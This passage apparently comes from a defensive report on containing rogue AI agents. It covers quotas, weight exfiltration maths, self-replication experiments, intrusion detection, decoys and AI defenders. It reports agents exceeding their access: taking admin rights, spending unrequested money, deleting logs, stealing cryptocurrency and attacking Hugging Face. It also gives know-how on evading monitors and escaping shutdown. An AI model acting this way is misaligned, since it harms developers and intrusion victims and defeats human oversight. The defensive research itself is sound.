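*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that agents may disregard resource quotas. An agent can easily do this when the quota exists only in its instructions. If the scheduler enforces the quota, the agent has to exploit a flaw in the scheduler or use a more powerful account. OpenAI's agents got administrator rights on a research cluster in July, so nothing running on a cluster should have access to the credential that changes its quotas.

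Many users have no enforced spending limit. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent with access to its operator's Amazon cloud account. In May, it rented five large servers for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done, and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July an OpenAI coding agent started 826 tasks that nobody had requested and used an estimated $78,000 worth of tokens. The agent had no spending cap or alert, and it deleted most of its logs.

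The Amazon bill grew by about $272 an hour on average. A $50 cap would have stopped the agent after 11 minutes if the system counted spending immediately. If the billing data were six hours old, the agent would have spent about $1,600 before the cap took effect. A quota on the number and size of servers avoids this delay because the provider checks it before starting a machine. A usage alert only notifies someone, who still has to stop the spending.

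Quotas don't prevent an agent from misusing the computing power it is allowed to use. OpenAI's agents did this when they attacked Hugging Face over the network, and a smaller quota might only have slowed them down.

The developer can still switch everything off. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

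Both of METR's reassuring conclusions assume the company is already looking. OpenAI took until July 29 to find and stop the last running version of the model family involved. If every job ended after a day unless a person renewed it, forgotten copies would stop by default, although long training runs would need an exemption.

### Copying out the weights

An agent that wants to run where its developer can't shut it down needs a copy of its weights. Agents usually work in a sandbox and send requests to a model on another machine, so taking over the sandbox doesn't give them the weights. Developers can encrypt the stored weights and let only a few accounts read them. But the server that runs the model must hold usable weights in memory, and an intruder who controls that server may be able to read them.

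The intruder then has to move a very large file. The time this takes, in seconds, is

8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Transferring one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9 days at 10 megabits per second.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
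| Same model over ten routes, each at this speed | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours |
| Same model, compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| Same model, compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| Smaller model | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 26 hours |

Using ten routes speeds up the intruder's transfer only if the speed limit applies to each route separately. A limit on the combined rate of all data leaving the building would keep the transfer at 9.3 days.

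The compression figures come from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies need compressed models to run efficiently, but a thief can compress a model much further and repair the damage later with extra training. The researchers report compressing the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of 16. After retraining, its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. The evidence for much higher compression in larger models is weaker because the researchers measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well a restored model performed.

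Repairing even that small model took a billion tokens of training. An agent that sent out its own weights this way would need a machine to retrain the copy before it worked well, and the retraining might change the copy's behavior.

Slower transfers give defenders more time to detect a theft. Brown and colleagues assume that defenders have a fixed chance p of detecting a theft each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a theft that takes 160 days succeeds about 20% of the time. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 shortens the theft to ten days and raises the success rate to about 90%.

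A limit on the total data leaving a data center protects model weights better than a limit on transfer speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB ever leaves, nobody can steal more than 10 GB over the network, whatever method they use. If the limit is below the smallest useful compressed size of the weights, waiting longer doesn't help an attacker. The limit must count all outgoing traffic, including traffic from the machine that enforces it, and it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

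Customers also need to receive data, so a strict total limit suits an unreleased research model much better than a popular chatbot. In the scenario that Brown and colleagues use for text, each user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million users would receive 30 gigabytes a day, at an average of less than 3 megabits per second. A hundred million users would receive 3 terabytes a day, three times the size of the model in the table.

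For a public service, developers can instead check that all outgoing data looks like normal answers to customers. An intruder then has to hide the weights inside answers to accounts it controls. With 10,000 accounts receiving 30 kilobytes a day each, moving a terabyte would take about nine years, even if every bit carried stolen data. If the intruder could compress the weights by a factor of 100, it would take about 33 days. Checks that make fake accounts harder to open would slow the theft further.

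*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining outbound limits with a rule that every message leaving a model server must match an incoming request. It reports that Anthropic already uses outbound limits. Brown and colleagues also favor watermarks hidden in the weights. These require few resources and can later show where a stolen copy came from, but they do not stop it from running.

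### Models that anyone can download

Transfer limits don't stop an agent from using another developer's model. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A misaligned agent that can't copy itself could install an open model on another machine and instruct it to continue the task. The new agent would be less capable, but the original developer could not switch it off.

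*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. The researchers told agents to break into a server through a flawed web application, install a model and its agent software there, and start it. An attempt succeeded if the installed model answered requests. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's open model Qwen. The results leave out runs in which the model refused.

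| Model | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The older Claude models always got control of the server but usually failed to move the weights or get the model running. Three months after Opus 4.5, these steps were mostly no longer a difficulty. Defenders should not count on them remaining hard, particularly since the strongest current models are newer than any in the table.

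In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and did not intervene. Each copy broke into the next server through a different flaw.

In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face on its own initiative because that was easier than copying them from the first machine. Blocking large outgoing transfers would not have stopped those runs, but restricting the server's downloads to an approved list of sources might have.

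Air and colleagues made the break-ins easy. The agents knew each server's address, and each server had one simple flaw, no defenses, and an application that stored a login for the whole machine. The servers also had the right hardware. Most AI models need graphics processors (GPUs) with a lot of memory, and few servers on the internet have them. The researchers think finding suitable servers with weaknesses is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread.

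### Keeping copies running

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that copies persist only if agents start new ones faster than defenders take old ones down. A copy that attacks one server an hour and succeeds 5% of the time makes a new copy every 20 hours on average. That success rate is slightly below the lowest that Air and colleagues measured for a copy attacking another server. The population of such copies shrinks if defenders remove them in less than 20 hours on average. If such a copy lasts ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion, it makes about 12 others.

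If better protection cuts the success rate to 0.1% per attempt, a copy that lasts ten days makes only about 0.24 others on average, and the population dies out. Patching and strong passwords on GPU servers therefore help even if they can't stop every attack. The population also stops growing when it runs out of suitable servers, so security at the companies that own them matters more here than security at other companies.

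### Accounts and money

An agent can also rent a GPU. Air and colleagues put the price of one that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2, the amount that the agent in the May incident spent on Amazon servers in one day would run one copy for 136 days. Cost alone is a weak obstacle for an agent with access to a company's account, but an agent with no money still has to get some.

Early research treated each of these steps separately. According to Air and colleagues, METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication identified agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. In 2025, the AI Security Institute released RepliBench, whose tests include buying computing power and passing identity checks. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best success rate rose from under 5% for a model from early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining computing power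 and money, and worse at installing themselves and staying in place.

These were simplified versions of the real tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed passing identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not reliably complete. The Palisade agents avoided those checks by breaking into machines whose owners had already passed them.

Evidence from real services is mixed. Mythos 5 failed to get a phone number or the money to buy one, but eventually found a way to do without. An OpenAI agent in a test took cryptocurrency from someone else's account to pay transaction fees, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own*. It found the account by searching for secret recovery phrases that people had left in public. A payment check that only confirms that the money arrives would not detect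 the theft.

*Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article from December, describes finding and paying for computing power as a surprisingly mundane obstacle to the spread of rogue agents. In its example, an autonomous AI hacker spent two weeks trying to steal the search company Perplexity's access to Amazon's AI service, to run advanced models at Perplexity's expense. The attempt failed, but the article presents the agent as directed by people and doesn't establish which control stopped it.

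Identity checks are weakest against stolen accounts. A cloud provider normally checks a customer's identity at sign-up, so an attacker who takes over an existing account avoids the check. In July, OpenAI's agents compromised accounts at four services, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026). A provider can make stolen accounts less useful by starting every customer with a GPU quota of zero and requiring a second proof of identity before raising it. This doesn't help with accounts that already have a high quota, which are the most attractive targets.

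### Customer-identification rules

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify their customers, much as banks must, and to report foreign customers to the department. Providers would also have to report certain transactions with foreigners that could result in the training of large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024).

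The Department of Commerce's know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud providers is still only a proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* describes the rule as still awaiting a final version in 2026 and says providers would have a year to comply after publication. VOVE ID, which has a commercial interest in identity checks, also says the government had added customer identification to its export license conditions for advanced AI chips by January 2026. Those conditions concern chips sent abroad, so they would not cover an agent renting a server in the United States.

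Even a final rule would miss much of the problem, because it was written to stop foreign hackers. An agent using a stolen American account would look like a domestic customer. The reports also concern training, but an escaped agent mainly needs to run a finished model, which takes far less computing power. Someone renting one GPU to run a copy of Qwen would look the same as thousands of legitimate customers.

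### Proposals for autonomous agents

A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (AI systems that could run hacking campaigns for weeks or months without human direction) recommends identity checks designed for agents. Providers would verify who deployed an agent, look for signs of tampering and confirm that it is acting in that person's interest. Financial companies could let only registered agents open accounts or make payments above a set amount. Customers would need more than a working payment card to access powerful closed models. Confirming whose interest an agent serves would be the hardest part, because a company's own misaligned agent could pass the other checks.

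The same report suggests that providers respond in stages. When they first suspect an agent, they could suspend its credentials or slow its processors. With strong evidence of a major threat, they could cut a building's power, network or cooling by hand, because an agent with advanced hacking skills might sabotage a digital off switch. A short suspension does little harm to an innocent customer, so a provider can act on weak evidence, but a power cut could stop many unrelated services. The report also recommends that governments agree in advance on joint shutdowns, since copies of an agent may run in several countries.

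It presents these measures as unvalidated starting points and concedes that computing power may stop being a bottleneck as models become more efficient and hardware more widespread. Some small marketplaces already rent GPUs for cryptocurrency with few identity checks, and Air and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen models can run on consumer graphics cards. Cloud providers can't suspend an agent that runs on a hacked gaming computer, and the owner may notice only that the computer has become slow.

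## Intrusion detection and response

A cloud provider can suspend an account, and a developer can stop a model, but only after someone notices a problem. Intrusion detection alerts people to such problems. In the earlier formula p/(p + d), detection and response together determine d, the chance that an attempt gets the intruder expelled.

### Five ways to notice an intruder

Suppose an AI agent has taken over an accountant's laptop and is looking for passwords. Defenders could detect it in any of five ways, and large organizations usually combine several.

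| Method | How it works | What might raise an alert here |
|---|---|---|
| Known-pattern rules | Compare activity with patterns from earlier attacks | A program reads the memory that holds login secrets |
| Anomaly detection | Compares activity with a record of what is normal | The accountant's login opens 400 files at 3 a.m. |
| Endpoint monitoring | A sensor on each machine records programs, files and connections | The spreadsheet program starts a command line |
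| Correlation | A central system combines logs from many machines | One login fails once on each of 12 servers |
| Decoys | Defenders plant fake files, accounts or services | Someone tries a password from a fake file |

Rules that match known attack patterns work best when attacks repeat. An ordinary computer worm runs the same code on every machine, so one rule can catch every copy. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expect AI agents to vary their methods and write new code as they go, which would make rules harder to write and outdated sooner. They also expect agents to stay below anomaly-detection thresholds and blend in with a company's own agents. These are forecasts, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing is known about how offensive agents behave in practice.

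The July intrusion at Hugging Face gives some support to the older methods. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to its existing detection rules and says they already cover those types of behavior. But Elastic sells the detection software and did the matching after Hugging Face had published its account, so this doesn't show that anyone would have picked out the alerts at the time.

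Detection also depends on the choice of product. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test in a staging copy of the institute's research platform, with the same detection systems as the real one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with sensors on individual machines, flagged some of the aggressive behavior, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. AISI doesn't give a percentage for the second system, so the test doesn't show how many agents it would catch.

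Even a weak detector can be useful against an intruder who has to take many steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Retrying helps an agent get past obstacles that only slow it down, but each attempt also gives the defender another chance to notice the agent.

### The race

Defenders win if

time to detect + time to respond < time the attacker needs

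The response is complete only when the intruder can no longer act. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, makes this point in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. He cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The fastest took 27 seconds.

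Suppose a company needs 10 minutes to raise an alert, 15 for an analyst to check it and 30 for a manager to approve disconnecting the machine. The total of 55 minutes is too slow to stop the average criminal. Using an AI model to cut the analyst's 15 minutes to one reduces the total to 41 minutes, which is still too slow. Letting the human analyst disconnect the machine immediately, without a manager's approval, reduces it to about 25 minutes, which is fast enough.

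Slowing an attack can also help defenders by giving them more time to stop it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's hardened range took more than five hours. The range had no security team, but that would have been enough time for a competent one to respond.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not especially fast by these standards. They took almost 13 hours to spread from one worker to several clusters, so a response within half a day would have prevented much of the damage.

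### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company records 10 million events a day. Its detection system wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events and correctly flags 90% of malicious ones. If an intruder causes 10 events, the system raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is true.

An intruder that leaves more recorded actions is easier to find. The table uses the Hugging Face attackers' average of about 3,500 recorded actions a day, along with the lowest and highest daily counts from noze. The last column assumes that analysts have time to check 200 alerts, chosen at random.

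| Malicious events | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true | True alerts among 200 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.2 |
| 1,130 | 1,017 | about 10,000 | 9% | 18 |
| 3,500 | 3,150 | about 10,000 | 24% | 48 |
| 7,677 | 6,909 | about 10,000 | 41% | 82 |

The analysts have a 17% chance of seeing at least one true alert if there are 10 malicious events, but would almost certainly see dozens if there are 3,500. The calculation is simplified because it treats each action as one event on the company's systems. Some of the real actions took place elsewhere, and one action can leave many log entries or none.

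A large number of actions makes an intruder easier to notice, but it also makes it harder to work out what the intruder has achieved. If one in a hundred of those 3,150 true alerts came from an action that worked, analysts would have to find about 32 alerts among more than 13,000. Hugging Face had this problem. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face's investigators grouped the 17,600 actions into 6,280 clusters. That is an average of fewer than three actions per cluster, so grouping alone still left a lot to read.

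Defenders can disconnect a machine as soon as they are fairly sure that an intruder is on it, even if they don't yet know which path the intruder took to reach it. They need to find that path afterward to learn which credentials to replace.

Correlating alerts from different detectors can remove many of the false ones. Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates and raises an alert only when both flag an event. If their errors are independent, the 10 million harmless events produce about 10 false alerts instead of 10,000. The chance of catching each malicious event falls from 90% to 81%, so the 10 malicious events produce about 8 true alerts, almost half of the total.

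Real detectors often err on the same events. An administrator who installs new software at midnight may set off both detectors, so false alerts would fall by less than calculated.

Evidence is harder to correlate when it is spread across several companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence in July and didn't connect their investigations until the 20th, a week after the intrusion ended. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an international exchange where AI developers, cloud providers and others would pool such evidence. It might have let the two companies connect their investigations days earlier, if OpenAI had recognized its own agents' activity as something to report.

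### Decoys

Decoys cause few false alarms because harmless activity rarely touches them. If a fake file contains a password that nobody has a reason to use, almost any attempt to use it deserves a response. However, a decoy only works if the intruder touches it, which is difficult to arrange.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against small language models attacking a simulated service that held private records. In the first experiment, the service leaked a real access key, and the decoys were elsewhere. The agent ignored every decoy, took the real key and copied the records. There was only one run in each setting, but the result makes sense, since an agent that already has a working key has little reason to explore.

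Ghifiardi then put a fake key in the place where the agent had found the real one, and ran 60 sessions with another model.

| Setting | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the system cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Real key replaced with a fake one | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

This is one of the few experiments that separate the effect of a decoy from that of ordinary repairs. Removing the real key stopped the theft with or without a decoy. The fake key added detection, at a rate of 95% (confidence interval roughly 76% to 99%). But an owner who didn't know the real key was exposed could not have replaced it, and would have faced the same situation as in the first experiment.

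Automated responses can be fast. In a scripted test on Google's cloud, an attacker with a valid key tried to log in to a decoy. Within about 0.3 seconds of that attempt, the system refused the attacker's next request without needing human approval. Meanwhile, another customer completed all 100 of its requests.

Other studies test decoys meant to keep the agent busy. AgentSnare, for example, leads an intruder to a fake machine and adds files and services based on what the intruder has done so far. According to *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), AgentSnare allowed no real exploitation on 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. Fifteen tasks are too few to establish a very low failure rate. If agents could break through on 18% of such tasks, they would still fail on all 15 about one time in 20.

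Agents may also learn to recognize decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an attacking agent identified widely available decoy systems 19% of the time with ordinary instructions and 97% of the time when its prompt described what to look for. The test didn't cover decoys that copy a company's real systems, which might be harder to spot. Some decoys contain hidden instructions meant to confuse or expose an AI agent, but developers increasingly train models to resist these.

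Planting more decoys helps only if the agent might come across them. An agent with an independent 20% chance of touching each of ten decoys has an 89% chance of touching at least one. But an agent that finds a real password first may ignore all ten, so fake credentials are most useful where an intruder is likely to look early, such as in a settings file or an internal wiki.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

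*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes experiments in which AI agents defended simulated networks against an attacking agent. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all the defended runs. Without defenders, attackers captured 41% to 100% of their targets, depending on the network. With defenders, the paper's headline figure is 0% to 55%.

That figure leaves out the weakest defenses. The table shows how many hidden markers, or flags, the attacker captured within an hour on two relatively simple networks. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a company's own machines, and their results were nearly identical.

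| Defenders | Six-machine network | 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

An agent that protected only one machine made little difference, because the attacker went through a similar machine nearby. The attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, which is above the headline range.

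The defenders got perfect scores on the 30-machine network by blocking connections by default and making every server unreachable. This kept the attacker out, but it would also have kept out employees and customers. The score counted only captured flags, so there was no penalty for taking the whole network offline.

The defenders then worked on two more realistic ranges. One simulated a technology company, and the other simulated a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defenders received network maps, administrator credentials and a 30-minute head start.

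| Range | Defender | Time to first detection | Machines taken over | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | – | 11 of 13 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | about 2 hours | 6 of 13 | 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | about 20 minutes | 11 of 13 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Two organizations | None | – | 16 | about 48 hours over five sessions |
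| Two organizations | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 of 15 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Two organizations | alias2-mini | never | 0 of 15 | 4 hours 39 minutes |

Faster detection did not lead to better results. At the technology company, alias2-mini detected the attacker in about a sixth of the time Opus 4.6 took, but it did not change any passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. On the other range, it never detected the attacker but lost nothing because strong passwords and limits on repeated logins were already in place.

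Opus 4.6 had the only clear success with detection and response. On the two-organization range, it blocked the attacker 16 minutes after first noticing it, and the attacker spent about six more hours trying to get back in. The attacker took no machines there and 16 on the undefended range, but the difference is less striking than it looks because the undefended attacker had about 48 hours. It took only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours.

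At the technology company, Opus 4.6 replaced the domain's passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found a new administrator password in the records of the defender's commands. Monitoring systems collect sensitive information from the whole network, so they need at least as much protection as the machines they monitor. OpenAI had a similar exposure on July 19, when agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

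The experiments had few runs per setting and, according to the paper, probably overestimate detection because the attacker was so noisy. Opus 4.6 is also much weaker than today's best models. AISI said in April that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response, but there was still nobody responding in its December range, where the GPT-6 models had a perfect record.

### Response times in the 2026 incidents

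The 2026 incidents show how long real organizations took to respond. The Hugging Face row starts with the agents' first command on a worker, and the PyPI row starts with the upload of Mythos 5's malicious package, because those times are better documented than the first alerts. Times are UTC.

| Where | Start | Containment step | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | Alert on June 27 | Service taken offline on July 5 | about 8 days |
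| Hugging Face | First command, July 11 at 16:07 | Last recorded action, July 13 at 14:14 | about 46 hours |
| OpenAI's research cluster | Alert on July 19 at 12:03 | Staff began stopping test runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| PyPI | Upload of the package | Automatic removal | under an hour |

A human decision clearly caused the longest delay. OpenAI's responders understood much of what caused the June 27 alert and still let the run continue, so a faster detector would have made no difference. On July 5, faced with an outage and an unauthorized administrator account, responders opened an incident at 19:50 and had a rebuilt service online by 01:16 the next morning.

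On July 19, staff investigated before they stopped anything, which gave the agents time to read the cloud secrets and take over an underlying machine. Staff also had to do more than stop the test runs. At 00:55 on July 20, almost 13 hours after the alert, they deleted an administrator account that an agent had created on July 19. Early that morning they also removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

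At Hugging Face, the delay came earlier in the process, because nobody had given the weekend's warnings enough priority.

PyPI's automatic removal of the package was much faster than any of the human responses, but 15 systems had already installed it.

### The dispute over automated defense

Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded from the July intrusion that defenders need AI. Hugging Face says its analysis agents let it "match the adversary's speed" during the investigation. OpenAI expects criminals and states to build groups of offensive agents more sophisticated than the ones in July. It calls for urgent upgrades to security controls and wider use of AI in defense. Both companies have a commercial interest in AI, though Hugging Face was also the victim of the attack.

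Hutchins thinks "machine speed" is mostly a sales pitch. He points out that automated attacks were already fast in 2003, when the number of machines infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that criminals' breakout times had been falling for years before chatbots became popular. In his view, companies lose because they rely on alerts to make up for weak security, and because stolen passwords keep working while people discuss what to do.

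He also argues that a defending AI has the harder job. An attacking agent usually learns at once whether a step worked, while a defender has to work out where the intruder is and which credentials it has taken, without breaking services that people depend on. The self-inflicted lockouts in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* support his argument.

Part of MalwareTech's argument is out of date. He cites Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs on an undefended range and estimates a cost of $8,000 to $42,000 for each success. GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded in all 12 runs on a harder range, at a median cost of $168. The comparison with worms is also imperfect, because an agent can look for another path when one is closed, whereas Slammer spread through one flaw in one way.

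Hutchins's main practical recommendation has held up better. He wants alerts that are rarely false, such as those for a program copying login secrets from memory, to trigger an immediate response that disconnects the machine and locks the affected credentials. Most endpoint software already has the features to do this, and neither step requires a language model. He would still prefer to keep the secrets out of reach, because then defenders wouldn't have to act faster than the attacker.

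The two sides partly agree. OpenAI is building a system to end test runs automatically if staff don't answer a page quickly, which is the kind of simple automation that Hutchins favors. They disagree mainly about where the delay usually occurs. AI sorting helps when analysts can't find the important alerts, as at Hugging Face, but not when they find them and then wait, as at OpenAI in June.

An AI reviewer that checks an action before it happens can stop it without defenders having to react faster than the agent. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions, and blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it tested. A company can do this only for agents that run inside its own software, so Hugging Face could not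 have put a reviewer in front of OpenAI's agents.

### The cost of cutting off legitimate work

An automatic response also acts on false alerts. Suppose an alert has probability q of being true. Disconnecting the machine avoids a loss L if the alert is true and costs C in lost work if it is false. Disconnecting is worthwhile when

q > C/(C + L)

If disconnecting a laptop over a false alarm costs $200 and a real intrusion would cost $100,000, the company should disconnect it whenever q, the probability that the alert is true, is above 0.2%. For a payment server, if an unnecessary shutdown costs $50,000 and an intrusion would still cost $100,000, the threshold is 33%. In the earlier false-alarm example, 24% of alerts were true on the day with 3,500 malicious events, which is enough to justify disconnecting the laptop but not the payment server. On the day with 10 malicious events, 0.09% were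 true, which is too few to justify disconnecting either machine.

If OpenAI had paused a test on June 27, it would have lost some computing time and delayed some results. Those losses were small enough that a fairly weak suspicion was sufficient reason to pause.

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured both the damage from attacks and the disruption from responding to them in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. An automated attack tool (not a language model) attacked a simulated network of 37 machines for two hours at a time. Defenders could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. They lost points for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine they disabled, in proportion to its importance.

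The table shows average costs (lower is better) with simulated employees at work. The focused attacker headed for one payroll machine, while the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Focused attacker: damage | Focused attacker: disruption | Exploring attacker: damage | Exploring attacker: disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
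| Best trained AI defender | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

The simple rule reduced the damage but caused about ten times as much disruption as the human defenders did. Against the focused attacker, it led to more than three times as much total harm as doing nothing. The trained AI defender did better than the rule, mainly because it acted less often, but against that attacker it was still worse than doing nothing.

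People had by far the lowest total against the exploring attacker. Against the focused one, they did about as well as a defender who did nothing. Only five people took part, so the averages are rough. All five had experience reading logs. The study also gave heavy weight to keeping machines available, so a company with more valuable secrets would get a different ranking.

False alerts caused much of the automated defenders' cost. Simulated employees raised the false alert rate for each kind of attack step at each check from 1.7% to 3.3%. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their approach is still far from practical for a real organization.

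Legitimate AI agents could cause more false alarms, even with decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, an agent with permission to use the service already had the correct key, but it found a fake one, used that instead and lost its access. If a company runs 1,000 agent tasks a day and 1% of them use a decoy, it will have ten false alarms a day from a method that is supposed to produce almost none.

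A mistaken automated response does less harm when it is narrow and temporary. Ghifiardi's system blocked a single client for 15 minutes, which gives a person time to check. A company could disconnect laptops and pause test runs automatically but require a person's approval before shutting down a payment server. It could also limit how many machines can be automatically disconnected in an hour, so that an intruder can't shut down the business by deliberately setting off alarms.

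Giving the whole job to an AI agent carries a further risk. The cheapest fully effective defender on the 30-machine network was one agent with complete control of every machine, at a cost of $1.31 to $2.05 a session. If that agent were misaligned, it would already control the whole network. An attacker might also take it over or steal its credentials. In an early run of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent read the defender's instructions on a shared machine, found administrator passwords in them and used these to get past the defenses. A company can avoid giving an agent that much power by letting it only recommend responses and having ordinary software carry out a short list of reversible actions.
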